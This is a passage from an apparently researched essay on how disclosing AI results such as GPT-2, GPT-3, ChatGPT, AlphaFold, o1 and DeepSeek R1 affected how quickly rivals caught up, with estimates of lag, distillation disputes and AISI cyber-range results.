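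Companies may respond much more slowly to a rival's success than to its failure. A company can stop a project as soon as its managers agree to, but it needs a suitable compound and years of testing before a new drug reaches patients. A rival's success also takes away some of the market. For both reasons, counts of follow-on drugs can't replace a study of companies' decisions. Krieger's result therefore supports the claim that news about feasibility changes those decisions, but it doesn't show how many months sooner good news would bring a second drug.

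### From more follow-on work to earlier discovery

The studies differ in how much the less informed side already knew, which determines what each effect can be a measure of.

| Study | Comparison | What differed | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boudreau and Lakhani | Code visible during a contest or only afterwards | Method; everyone saw the scores | Best score of 100 against 71, with fewer entrants |
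| Hegde and colleagues | US patents and their European twins, before and after the law | How soon Americans noticed both news and method | 14.7% more citations |
| Gross | Shorter and longer wartime secrecy | News, method and sometimes products | Nearly 15% more likely to be cited, for non-contractors |
| Furman and colleagues | Areas near patent libraries and near other libraries | Mostly method | 18% more local patents |
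| Moser and Nicholas | Prize-winning and other exhibits | Publicity | 40% more patenting |
| Krieger | Projects closer to and further from a rival's failed drug | Mostly feasibility news, but bad | More than twice as likely to stop |

The rows cannot meaningfully be subtracted from one another, because they measure different things in different periods. For example, subtracting the effect of a patent library from that of lifting a secrecy order would not give the effect of news, since a citation to a 1945 patent and an extra patent filed near a library in 1985 have no common unit.

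Most of the outcomes also count work that builds on the first invention. An inventor who cites a patent has usually learned from it, or at least has to distinguish the new invention from it. Someone who reaches the same result without seeing the method has nothing to cite, and the patent office often rejects the application. These data therefore include almost no independent discoveries, and disclosure can reduce the number of such discoveries while citations rise.

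A higher rate of invention does not necessarily mean that any given invention arrives sooner. If the 18 per cent rise near patent libraries meant that every local inventor's hazard rate had risen by 18 per cent, someone who would have needed five years on average would need about 4.2, or roughly nine months less. But the same rise could consist entirely of inventions that nobody nearby would otherwise have attempted, with no effect on the five-year project. To distinguish these cases, a study would have to follow particular problems from before the disclosure.

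The typical patented invention also differs from a balloon or a laser in how much people doubted that it was possible. Few chemists doubt that a slightly better dye or solvent can exist, so *p* is already high and news that someone has made one should change little. They lack the method, so studies of patents are bound to find that the method matters. News could matter far more than these figures suggest for a system that most capable people believe to be impossible, but hardly any of the inventions in the patent samples were like that.

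## Language models from GPT-2 to ChatGPT

A language model is a program trained to predict the next word in a text. Researchers measure its size by its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. In 2019 few AI researchers doubted that a bigger model would write better text, but many doubted that the improvement would be worth the cost. OpenAI, a research company, changed many of their minds with GPT-2 that year and GPT-3 in 2020. In 2022 its chatbot, ChatGPT, showed how many people wanted to use such a model. The evidence on how rivals responded comes mainly from interviews and from timelines that researchers reconstructed afterwards.

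### GPT-2 and its copies

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 but withheld the largest version, which had 1.5 billion parameters, because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and abuse. It published a paper, some of the code and a version less than a tenth the size, then released larger versions over the following months. Other researchers therefore knew about the result and most of the method but didn't have the full model.

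*The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral thesis based on 42 interviews, describes one attempt to reproduce GPT-2. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced in June 2019 that he had reproduced the largest version. He had never worked with this kind of model, and it took him about 200 hours. He said that OpenAI's published code was "basically 80% of what you need". Google let him use its AI chips for free, and he estimated that this use was worth about $43,000. His model was much worse than GPT-2, and another researcher thought he had trained it on too little data. Leahy had planned to publish it, but a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, persuaded him that doing so would undermine an early attempt to make caution normal in AI research.

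Secrecy was part of what attracted Leahy. He told Shevlane that OpenAI had made GPT-2 into a myth, and that putting something off limits makes it more enticing. Bostrom had warned that trying to conceal an idea can draw attention to it. Without the secrecy, Leahy might have spent his vacation on something else.

Two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, succeeded where Leahy had failed. In August 2019 they publicly posted a model that performed roughly as well as the largest GPT-2. They had used about $500,000 worth of free computing from Google, most of it on nine further training runs that never beat their first. Gokaslan thought a patient person could have done it for under $10,000. The software company Salesforce posted a slightly larger model in September, and OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November. A senior member of OpenAI told Shevlane that the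 spread of similar models had contributed to that decision.

Google had a commercial reason to be generous. Code for training a large model has to suit a particular type of chip, and for a time Google's chips were by far the easiest to use for models like GPT-2. Gokaslan believed that Google wanted research papers to advertise this. Nvidia, which makes competing chips, published its own training code, called Megatron, in August 2019. Gokaslan said that a high-school student with that code and enough money could train such a model. The demonstration of GPT-2 had given both companies a reason to help imitators, regardless of what OpenAI wanted.

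The Brown model's makers worked from OpenAI's paper, so it was not an independent discovery. Some rivals could have moved faster than its six-month lag suggests. A team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built a similar model, Grover, in about two months that spring, but at first gave the largest version only to researchers who asked for it. Nvidia trained a model five times the size of GPT-2 and kept it private. The start-ups Hugging Face and AI21 also held back large models until OpenAI released its own. Shevlane estimates that OpenAI's policy kept comparable models out of a malicious user's reach for about four to seven months, and some of that delay came from companies that could have released such models sooner but chose not to.

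### GPT-3 and the laboratories that followed

OpenAI described GPT-3 in a paper on 28 May 2020. The model had 175 billion parameters and took more than 100 times as much computation to train as GPT-2. A user could give it a few examples of a task, such as translating words into French, and it would often do the next one correctly without further training.

Part of the insight behind GPT-3 was already public. In January 2020, researchers at OpenAI had reported that a model's prediction error *L* falls smoothly as training computation *C* increases, roughly as

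*L* ∝ *C*^(−0.05)

if the model and its training data grow to match. Ten times as much computation therefore cuts the error by about 11 per cent. This told a laboratory what it would gain in prediction, but not what a model could do with the improvement. The GPT-3 paper supplied that information, with a detailed account of the model's design.

OpenAI tried to keep the GPT-3 paper from attracting attention. A staff member told Shevlane that the company delayed it for months, partly out of concern about speeding up the field, and then released "a really big, dull paper". Worldwide searches for "GPT-3" stayed at 1 or 2 per cent of their peak until 11 July. They peaked in the week of 19 July, after OpenAI had given some outsiders access through an API, a service that lets people send text to a model without having a copy of it. The most popular Twitter posts about GPT-3 showed it writing working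 software. As with Sarpi and the spyglass, a written report had less effect than a working example. But the searches measure public interest, and the people who could build a rival had probably read the paper in May.

Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, written for Rethink Priorities in 2022, is the fullest study of how other developers caught up with GPT-3. Cottier compared nine models and consulted about 30 experts. He found that DeepMind, Google's sister company, had a better model, Gopher, seven months after the GPT-3 paper. Meta published OPT-175B, a deliberate replication that performed about as well as GPT-3, 23 months after the paper.

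These two lags have different endpoints. The Gopher lag ends when DeepMind finished training the model in December 2020, a year before publishing it, while Cottier dates OPT-175B by its publication, about four months after its training ended.

| Model | Paper on GPT-3 to end of training | Paper on GPT-3 to publication |
|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 7 months | 18 months |
| OPT-175B | About 19 months | 23 months |

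The starting point is also uncertain. Cottier's best guess is that OpenAI finished training GPT-3 in October 2019, in which case Gopher was 14 months behind. From public announcements alone, the first follower seemed to be HyperCLOVA, which the South Korean company Naver announced a year after the GPT-3 paper.

### Was GPT-3 early?

To estimate how much GPT-3 sped up its rivals, Cottier first asked when people would have expected a model like it, and combined three answers.

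He first estimated when the computation used to train AI systems would reach the roughly 3 × 10²³ operations that GPT-3 required, by extending the trend from before GPT-3. Different choices of trend gave dates from 9 to 75 months after the paper, with a weighted average of about 25 months. But these dates are for an average notable system, and GPT-3 was among those that used the most computation. Systems ten times above the trend were fairly common, so he also estimated when the trend would reach a tenth of GPT-3's computation. That date was only two months after the paper.

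The remaining answer came from a researcher who had trained large models at an AI safety laboratory. The researcher said in passing that GPT-3 had "probably" brought forward other laboratories' move towards large models by about a year, but that it was hard to know. Cottier treated this as an expected date 12 months after the paper.

| Basis | Expected months after the paper | Weight | Contribution |
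|---|---|---|---|
| Average trend in computation | 25 | 30% | 7.5 months |
| Upper range of the trend | 2 | 50% | 1.0 month |
| One researcher's remark | 12 | 20% | 2.4 months |

The contributions add up to 11 months, and Cottier gave a 90 per cent interval of 5 to 17. More than two-thirds of the total comes from the average trend, though he thought the upper range was closer to what he wanted to measure. Removing the average trend and keeping the other weights in proportion would reduce the result to about five months, while removing the researcher's remark would hardly change it.

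The interval is too narrow as well. Cottier gave each of the three answers a margin of 10 months, which was the standard deviation of four of his five trend readings. A 90 per cent interval for a normal distribution extends 1.64 standard deviations each way, so his method should have produced a range of about 1 to 21 months. Even that range assumes the errors are independent, but two of the answers rest on the same data, and Cottier says his interval should probably be wider for this reason.

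A model can also arrive early without speeding up anyone else's work. If rivals had ignored GPT-3, it would still have been 11 months ahead of the trend. Of the three, only the researcher's remark concerns rivals' behaviour, and Cottier had to reinterpret it as a forecast of when such a model would appear.

### From eleven months to six

Cottier guessed that knowledge of GPT-3 had accelerated work at DeepMind and Google by six months, with an interval of 1 to 18 months. He started from the 11 months and lowered it partly because laboratories had been growing more interested in large language models since about 2018, and partly because Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, told him that GPT-3 had been impressive as engineering but not surprising. He widened the interval because he knew almost nothing about what either company had been planning.

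His best evidence on DeepMind came from Geoffrey Irving, a senior researcher on Gopher. Irving told him that colleagues had begun scaling up language models soon after he arrived in October 2019, well before the GPT-3 paper, and that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". This resembles the Soviet bomb project, where a small programme already existed before Hiroshima and the news helped its leaders get more resources. Irving's account rules out GPT-3 as the reason DeepMind started, but DeepMind might still have moved much more slowly without it.

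Irving didn't say whether the push came from the paper, the publicity in July or something that people at DeepMind had heard earlier. He had come from OpenAI. There is no sign that he passed on anything confidential, but anyone who had worked there would have known how seriously the company took scaling. People often move between AI companies, which makes it hard for historians to decide when the news arrived. The same problem arises with Vienna's porcelain makers, who hired a kiln master from Meissen.

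Google was also closer to matching GPT-3 than the 11 months suggest. In January 2020 it had described Meena, a chatbot trained with roughly a third as much computation as GPT-3. Turc said Google clearly had the resources to build something on GPT-3's scale before OpenAI did, but she could not say whether it would have made this a priority. Cottier concludes that Google and DeepMind had the chips, data and engineers they needed, and lacked only the insight that such models were so useful and would improve so predictably with scale. If he is right, they resembled the doubter in the search model, who has the means to succeed but puts too low a probability on the result.

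Cottier's central figures together imply that without GPT-3, DeepMind would have finished a model like Gopher 13 months after May 2020 instead of seven. But he also estimates that if OpenAI had published nothing, it would have taken anyone else six months to match GPT-3. Gopher took longer than that even though DeepMind knew about GPT-3. Cottier seems to have reused an estimate of acceleration as an estimate of lag. The wide intervals make the problem easy to miss, but the two central figures can't easily both be right.

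A sceptic could reasonably put the acceleration near the bottom of Cottier's range, because DeepMind was already at work and Google had come within a factor of about three of GPT-3's computation. But no other company is known to have finished a comparable model in the six months after the paper. A company that was already close would probably have announced one by then, unless it kept its work secret, as DeepMind did with Gopher for a year.

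### What held back everyone else

Smaller groups believed in GPT-3 as soon as they saw it but could not afford to build their own. In July 2020 Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao started EleutherAI, an online volunteer group that wanted to replicate GPT-3 openly. Stella Biderman, who later ran it, told the US Senate that its founders thought OpenAI's refusal to release the model was stifling research. The demonstration and the secrecy had together created a new competitor. EleutherAI released a model with 6 billion parameters in 2021 and one with 20 billion, still only about a ninth the size of GPT-3, in February 2022.

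EleutherAI's main obstacle was access to chips. Google's free programme could not provide enough chips for long enough, and by December 2020 the group was ready to give up on a model of GPT-3's size. Then CoreWeave, a former cryptocurrency-mining company moving into cloud computing, offered to buy Nvidia chips and let the volunteers train the model on them in return for help testing them. A global chip shortage delayed the order. Splitting the model across many machines was also harder than anything Leahy had faced with GPT-2, though he thought five to ten good engineers could manage it.

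In the projects that Rethink Priorities examined, a typical developer spent about 16 times as much on computing as on salaries. Cottier ranked computing as the biggest obstacle and expertise as the second biggest. Universities, volunteers and government laboratories had heard the same news as DeepMind, but he was 85 per cent confident that nobody had built a publicly known model of this class in the two years after the paper without the involvement of a technology company that had more than $10 million.

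Published code would have made a modest difference. Cottier guesses that if OpenAI had released its GPT-3 training code, EleutherAI would have finished its 20-billion-parameter model two months sooner, with a 90 per cent interval of one to six months. He guesses that Meta would have saved only two weeks, because it had more engineers and more experience. He estimates that having to assemble training data delayed EleutherAI by four weeks.

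The GPT-3 paper had already saved other developers some work by listing the model's hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training, such as how fast the model adjusts to each batch of text. Finding good settings by trial and error can take many expensive training runs. Cottier estimates that knowing them saves about 8 per cent of the computing cost of a replication. EleutherAI copied many of its settings from GPT-3, and Cottier puts the time this saved at two weeks in one part of his study and one month in another.

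Meta's replication took 78 days, including 33 days of training, so most of the 19 months before OPT-175B was ready had passed before Meta started. Waiting also saved money. Cottier estimates that the final training run cost $1.7 million, compared with $12 million for GPT-3, partly because Nvidia had released much more efficient chips. Falling costs would have brought more companies into the field by 2022 even if GPT-3 had impressed no one, just as better lenses might have led several people to build telescopes around 1608.

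### ChatGPT and the decision to release

Google already had strong evidence that a computer could hold a conversation when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It had demonstrated LaMDA, a language model built for dialogue, in May 2021. In June 2022 one of its engineers told the Washington Post that he believed LaMDA was sentient, a claim Google denied. Google also described PaLM in April 2022, a model with 540 billion parameters that beat GPT-3 and other large models on nearly all of the standard English tests its researchers tried.

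ChatGPT's method was not new either. OpenAI took a model from the GPT-3.5 series, which it had finished training early that year, and refined it with human feedback. In this technique, people compare a model's answers, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. OpenAI had published a detailed paper on the technique months before the release, and paying customers could already use closely related models through its API. The November release was new in letting anyone talk to such a model for free on an ordinary web page.

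A million people signed up for ChatGPT within five days. The bank UBS estimated that by January about 100 million people were using it each month. The New York Times reported in December that Google's managers had declared a "code red" and told several teams to switch to developing AI products. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, 68 days after ChatGPT appeared, and opened it to the public in the United States and Britain on 21 March. Bard ran on a smaller version of LaMDA.

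Google could respond so quickly because it did not have to invent anything. The news had changed Google's estimate of what a chatbot was worth and of what the company would lose by leaving the market to OpenAI and its main investor, Microsoft. In the search model, this changes *V*, the value of the prize, but hardly changes *p*, the probability that the project is feasible. Matching OpenAI's best model took much longer. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Google did not announce Gemini Ultra, which it said was better on most tests, until December.

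ChatGPT did settle one feasibility question for Google, whether a large company could release such a system to the public without a disaster. Turc told Cottier that ethical concerns were the main reason Google held LaMDA back, and that the company was wary of using generative models even in its own products. At a staff meeting reported by CNBC in December 2022, the head of Google's AI research said that the company had to be more careful than a start-up because its reputation was at stake. Google had reason to be careful. Two weeks before ChatGPT appeared, Meta had released Galactica, a language model for scientists, and withdrew its public demonstration after three days because it produced convincing nonsense. ChatGPT also made things up, but millions of people still used it.

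Other companies followed a similar pattern. The Chinese search company Baidu had built a model with 260 billion parameters in 2021 and showed its own chatbot in March 2023. Investors also responded to the demand. Three researchers from DeepMind and Meta, who already knew how to build language models, founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023. They raised €105 million in June and released their first model in September. Before ChatGPT, they would probably have struggled to raise so much without a product.

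The release also let outsiders learn from OpenAI's models directly. In March 2023 a group at Stanford University used one of them to generate 52,000 examples of instructions and answers, and trained a small Meta model on them for less than $600. Training one model on the outputs of another is called *distillation*. The resulting model, Alpaca, followed instructions much like the OpenAI model in simple tests, though it contained far less knowledge. Like the spyglasses copied in Paris, Alpaca was a product of artefact access.

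### Anthropic's decision in 2022

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, had a chatbot before ChatGPT came out. In a March 2023 statement on AI safety, the company said it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and had decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it to the public. It said it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities, and that it tried to be careful about demonstrating what the most advanced models could do, even without publishing how they worked. It had since begun to offer Claude because the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed.

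This is a rare case of a developer acting on the belief that a demonstration alone accelerates rivals. Anthropic gave up the chance to be first in a market that turned out to be enormous. But the statement appeared after ChatGPT had succeeded, when Anthropic had every reason to describe its lateness as caution. Anthropic was also small and may not have been ready to serve millions of users.

If the reason was genuine, the delay may have postponed the rush by a few months at most. OpenAI released ChatGPT before the end of 2022, so Google responded to ChatGPT that winter as it would have responded to Claude that summer. The New York Times reported that OpenAI prepared ChatGPT in about two weeks, partly because executives worried that another company would release a chatbot first. Managers at Hughes had called their press conference on the ruby laser for much the same reason.

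### Once everyone knows

In 2021 EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model* defended the group's plan to publish a model of the kind OpenAI had chosen to keep private. It argued that more than 99 per cent of the damage from GPT-3 was done when OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper, which showed how simple such a model was to build. "The only secret was that it was possible," it said, echoing the old claim about the atomic bomb. It added that anyone with enough money could now buy the chips, so keeping the model private would stop only researchers with small budgets, including those who wanted to make AI safer. Leahy had similarly said in VentureBeat's *Meet the people trying to replicate and open-source OpenAI's GPT-3* that models of this kind would become a commodity whether or not EleutherAI released one.

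The argument is strongest for companies like DeepMind, which needed nothing from OpenAI except a reason to go faster, and much weaker for everyone else. EleutherAI reasoned that if volunteers with donated computing could build a GPT-3, almost anybody could, but its volunteers never built a model that large. People outside the big companies could not download a comparable model until 2022, so keeping GPT-3 behind an API delayed their access by about two years. EleutherAI would answer that the most dangerous users are also the best funded, so the delay gave no protection against them.

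The group's six examples of rivals that had already caught up are also mixed evidence. Two of them, Nvidia's Megatron and Microsoft's Turing-NLG, came out before the GPT-3 paper, so they can't have been responses to it. They are better evidence that the field was moving towards large models anyway. Two others, Google's Switch Transformer and the Chinese model Wudao 2.0, had more parameters than GPT-3 but used only some of them for each word, so their parameter counts overstate how much computation they needed.

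The idea that the only secret is whether something can be built overlooks the technical details that are published, as Wiener did when he ignored the Smyth Report. The GPT-3 paper gave the model's architecture and settings as well as showing that it worked. EleutherAI relied on those settings because it could not afford to search for its own. An announcement only that a large model could translate and write code would have given Google and DeepMind most of what they needed, since they could work out the rest, but it would have been less useful to a group with donated chips.

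EleutherAI and Anthropic acted differently, but both thought that the first public demonstration of a new capability does the most to speed up rivals. EleutherAI concluded that withholding a model after that had little point, and Anthropic concluded that a developer should hesitate before giving the first demonstration. Leahy told Shevlane that before GPT-3 most researchers had thought scaling was silly. He thought their skepticism had usefully slowed progress, and said OpenAI had "torched" it. EleutherAI said it would not release a model vastly larger than any that existed, because no one could know what it might be able to do.

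## AlphaFold, reasoning models and frontier AI since 2024

At the start of December 2020, DeepMind gave a 30-minute talk about AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. DeepMind didn't publish the full method and code until 15 July 2021, so for seven and a half months its rivals had only the results and an outline to work from.

The results came from CASP14, a contest in which research groups predict protein structures that experimenters have solved but not yet made public. AlphaFold 2's median score was 92.4 out of 100. Its median error in placing a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, while the next best method's was 2.8. David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington came second.

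*Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network* (Baek, DiMaio and colleagues, 2021) lists five ideas that Baker's team took from the talk. AlphaFold 2 started from the raw sequences of related proteins, while earlier programs used statistics calculated from those sequences. It used attention, a technique that relates distant parts of a sequence to each other. It passed information back and forth between the sequence and a map of distances within the protein. It adjusted the positions of the atoms directly. DeepMind also trained the whole system together, using the errors in the final structure.

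The team tried these ideas in different combinations and soon had a network that did considerably better than its own contest entry. The team then added a third track, which works on the three-dimensional structure at the same time as the sequence and the distance map. It entered the resulting system, RoseTTAFold, in a continuous blind test of prediction servers on 15 May 2021, five and a half months after the talk. RoseTTAFold beat every other server in that test over the next five weeks.

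RoseTTAFold was still less accurate than AlphaFold 2. On the CASP14 proteins, its errors averaged about 2.6 ångströms when it was confident, though this can't be compared directly with DeepMind's median for all cases. Baek and colleagues suggest hardware may explain part of the difference. Their chips had too little memory for large proteins, so they trained on pieces totalling 260 amino acids. DeepMind had also reported using several chips for days on a single prediction, while RoseTTAFold needed about ten minutes on one chip, after a search for related proteins.

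Baker told Science that "our work is really based on their advances", according to GeekWire. RoseTTAFold was not an independent discovery, because DeepMind's talk had disclosed part of the method. Baek and colleagues say the talk also raised the question of whether anyone outside "a world-leading deep learning company" could reach such accuracy. In the search model, any firm can do what another firm can, but Baker's group, the best-placed rival, wasn't sure that this was true.

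The talk probably saved Baker's laboratory a lot of time, since its approach had been far behind in the contest. But DeepMind had submitted its paper in May 2021, so the code would probably have come out that summer anyway. RoseTTAFold gave other scientists a tool of this kind at most about two months sooner. Volunteers led by the programmer Phil Wang also tried to rebuild AlphaFold 2 from what DeepMind had revealed, but they had not finished when the official code appeared.

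### AlphaFold 3

DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs revealed AlphaFold 3 in stages. On 31 October 2023 they posted results from an unfinished version that could predict how proteins bind to drugs, DNA and other molecules, but did not explain how it worked. A detailed paper followed on 8 May 2024, without the code. Scientists could use the program through a website that limited daily predictions and barred commercial use. More than 1,000 people signed a letter of complaint, and DeepMind released the code to academics on 11 November.

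By then others had built their own versions from the paper. The Chinese company Baidu described HelixFold3 in August, and the American start-up Chai Discovery released Chai-1 on 9 September, four months after the paper. Chai reported that its model succeeded in 77 per cent of cases on a standard drug-binding test, compared with 76 per cent for AlphaFold 3. A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released Boltz-1 on 17 November, only six days after DeepMind's code came out, so the group must have worked from the paper.

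This staged release comes close to separating the effect of knowing that a system works from the effect of knowing how it works. Rivals knew for six months what the new AlphaFold could do, and none is known to have matched it in that time. At least one matched it within four months of reading how it worked. Rivals learned little from the earlier news because Baker's laboratory had already described a less accurate program that handled the same range of molecules, and nobody in the field doubted that a better one was possible.

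The comparison has weaknesses. Somebody might have caught up within ten months of the first results even without the paper. Chai Discovery did not exist when DeepMind posted those results. AlphaFold 2's code had been public since 2021, so many more people knew how to build such a system in 2024 than in 2020. That may explain why several groups equalled AlphaFold 3, whereas only one had come near AlphaFold 2.

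### OpenAI's o1 and the models that followed

OpenAI previewed o1, the first of what are now called reasoning models, on 12 September 2024. Earlier language models usually answered straight away, whereas o1 first wrote out a long chain of reasoning in which it could correct mistakes. OpenAI reported that the full version solved 74 per cent of the problems in the AIME, a difficult American mathematics contest, compared with 9 per cent for its earlier model GPT-4o.

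OpenAI said it had trained o1 with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. It published graphs showing that the model's accuracy rose with more training and with more time spent reasoning before it answered. But it hid the raw reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason, and showed only summaries and a few complete examples. Rivals therefore learned that the approach worked and could see some of its properties, but they got few details of the method.

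Several companies soon had reasoning models of their own.

| Developer | Model | Date | Days after o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | R1-Lite-Preview | 20 November 2024 | 69 |
| Alibaba | QwQ-32B-Preview | 28 November 2024 | 77 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 19 December 2024 | 98 |
| DeepSeek | R1 | 20 January 2025 | 130 |
| Moonshot | Kimi k1.5 | 20 January 2025 | 130 |

*Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), a newsletter from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, treats both RoseTTAFold and the reasoning models as evidence of "four minute mile" effects, in which one laboratory's breakthrough makes others realise they can do it too. The running records are poor evidence for such an effect, as Landy's case showed, and the dates in the table can't establish one either. What the companies knew before September 2024 matters more.

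Flood Sung, a researcher at the Beijing start-up Moonshot, wrote in January 2025 that one of the company's co-founders had shown more than a year earlier that long written reasoning greatly improved a small model's arithmetic. The company had worked on helping its models read long documents instead, mainly because generating long answers was slow and expensive. After o1, it decided that better performance was worth the cost. In the search model, o1 changed Moonshot's estimate of the prize *V* more than its estimate of *p*.

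In February 2024, seven months before o1, DeepSeek, another Chinese company, published the reinforcement learning algorithm it later used for R1. In the first version of its R1 paper, DeepSeek credited OpenAI with being the first to improve results by lengthening a model's reasoning. Mark Chen, a senior research leader at OpenAI, wrote that DeepSeek had "independently found some of the core ideas" behind o1. His remark is some evidence of independent discovery, because a competitor has little reason to give DeepSeek that credit.

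The news also got out before the preview. Reuters reported in November 2023 that OpenAI researchers were excited about progress in mathematics on a project called Q\*, and in July 2024 it described a successor, Strawberry. Rivals who took these reports seriously had up to ten months' warning, while others may have waited until they saw a working model.

Meta released its first flagship reasoning model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, almost 19 months after o1-preview. It had enough chips and money to do so sooner, and from January 2025 it also had DeepSeek's published method. A table of fast followers leaves out slow cases like this one.

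### How DeepSeek trained R1

Developers who knew only that reinforcement learning had produced o1 still had to choose among several methods. They could train a second model to grade each step of the reasoning, or have the model search through a tree of possible steps, as chess programs do. Many outsiders guessed that OpenAI had done one of these, but DeepSeek and Moonshot both ended up using a simpler approach.

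Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe the method in detail. They began with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model that had learned only to predict text, and gave it questions in subjects such as mathematics and programming. The model wrote 16 answers to each question. A program gave each answer a reward *r* based on whether the final result was correct and the layout was right, and then calculated the answer's advantage,

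*A* = (*r* − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards).

Training made answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose four of sixteen answers are correct and earn 1, while the other twelve earn 0, with no score for the reasoning itself. Subtracting the mean reward of 0.25 and dividing by the standard deviation of about 0.43 gives each correct answer an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6.

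The first model, R1-Zero, improved its AIME score from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent over 10,400 training steps, in which it wrote about 5.3 million answers. Its answers grew longer as it began to check its work and try other approaches, although nobody had given it examples of this. They were also hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so for R1 the team added several thousand examples of readable reasoning and more rounds of training.

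The method works only if the starting model is already right some of the time. If all 16 answers are wrong, they all earn the same reward and the model learns nothing about how to solve the problem. DeepSeek's researchers have said their smaller models improved little on the AIME under similar training. A company that tried the method in 2022 with a much weaker model might well have concluded that it didn't work. By late 2024 several companies had good enough base models, which could have led them to the same idea at about the same time.

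A lack of computing power probably did not delay DeepSeek's R1. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, including the base model, and its rough guess for o1 is ten times as many. DeepSeek had learned to use computing power more efficiently, and R1's total was only about a fifth of Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released almost two years earlier.

DeepSeek reported that the reinforcement learning took about eight days on 512 chips for R1-Zero and a few days more for R1. With a base model and an algorithm ready, the company could have started this training after hearing about o1 and still finished by January. The 130-day gap between o1-preview and R1 therefore does not prove parallel work, unlike the gap of less than three weeks between New Glenn's landing and LandSpace's first attempt.

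The base model limited how much OpenAI's news could have accelerated R1. DeepSeek released that model, V3, on 26 December 2024 and could hardly have finished R1 many months before it had a model that strong. Without the news, R1 might have arrived later, perhaps in mid-2025, but nobody outside DeepSeek knows how high a priority the work had before September. The acceleration was probably larger at Moonshot, because the idea had gone unused there for more than a year.

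### Distillation

OpenAI told the *Financial Times* in January 2025 that it had seen evidence that DeepSeek trained R1 on text from OpenAI's models. If so, R1 depended on access to those models as well as on news of them. Guo and colleagues say they trained R1's base model on ordinary web pages and e-books. They acknowledge that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that the base model may have learned from these indirectly. They say they did not deliberately add such text in the last phase of that training. When *Nature* reviewed the paper in 2025, DeepSeek also told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models.

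OpenAI hid o1's reasoning, which makes heavy copying of o1 less likely. A customer could collect the model's final answers, but not the reasoning that led to them, which was the useful part. R1-Zero's method needs only problems with answers that a program can check, and these are plentiful. DeepSeek later applied the same kind of training to Qwen2-7B, a small model that Alibaba had released three months before o1, and it also became much better at mathematics. This shows that a developer did not need o1's text to get the effect, though it does not establish what DeepSeek actually used.

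R1 itself was much easier to copy, because DeepSeek published the weights, the method and the full reasoning text. It also used R1's output to train smaller models, including some from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series. According to figures compiled by Epoch AI, a version with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 per cent on the AIME, close to R1's 79.8. Versions with 7 billion and 1.5 billion parameters scored 55.5 and 28.9 per cent, so there is a limit to how much a small model can learn this way. Within days, a group at the University of California, Berkeley reproduced the basic effect of R1-Zero on a number puzzle, and said the computing had cost less than $30.

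In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed about 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. OpenAI complained about DeepSeek to a congressional committee in the same month. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accused, and outsiders can't check Anthropic's account records.

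Any benefit probably varied widely. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax could have obtained about 100 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), whereas distilling R1 took only about 4 billion. It cites the researcher Nathan Lambert, who thinks that much data could meaningfully improve a model's later training but that strong reasoning usually also requires large-scale reinforcement learning. If DeepSeek's exchanges averaged as many tokens as MiniMax's, DeepSeek would have obtained little more than 1 billion. Because the accusations concern Claude, they provide little evidence about whether R1 was independent of o1.

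Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation lets a follower reach the same broad abilities with several times less computation, a reduction that is probably too small to close a tenfold gap. A follower that depends on distillation also has to wait for the better model to come out. Distillation can therefore greatly shorten a lag, but a company that relies on it alone is unlikely to take the lead.

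### Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

A much shorter gap appeared in the spring of 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has an exercise in which a model must complete a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network has no active defenders, so a model that succeeds might still be unable to break into a well-protected company.

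In April, AISI found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all 32 steps of the exercise. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that GPT-5.5 had finished the same exercise in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer version of Mythos Preview in 6 of 10.

OpenAI cannot have trained GPT-5.5 in response to Mythos Preview, since both appeared in the same month. Epoch AI uses three months as a plausible length for a single training run, and designing the model, collecting data and testing take additional time. The two companies must have been working in parallel. As with Irvine and Leiden's protein structures, one result was made public after the other, although both teams had been at work for a long time.

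In February, AISI had estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Both models did much better than that trend predicted, which makes the coincidence more striking. Similar causes probably acted on both companies, which buy chips from the same few suppliers, hire from the same pool of researchers and read the same papers. Someone at one company might also have heard in advance what the other's model could do.

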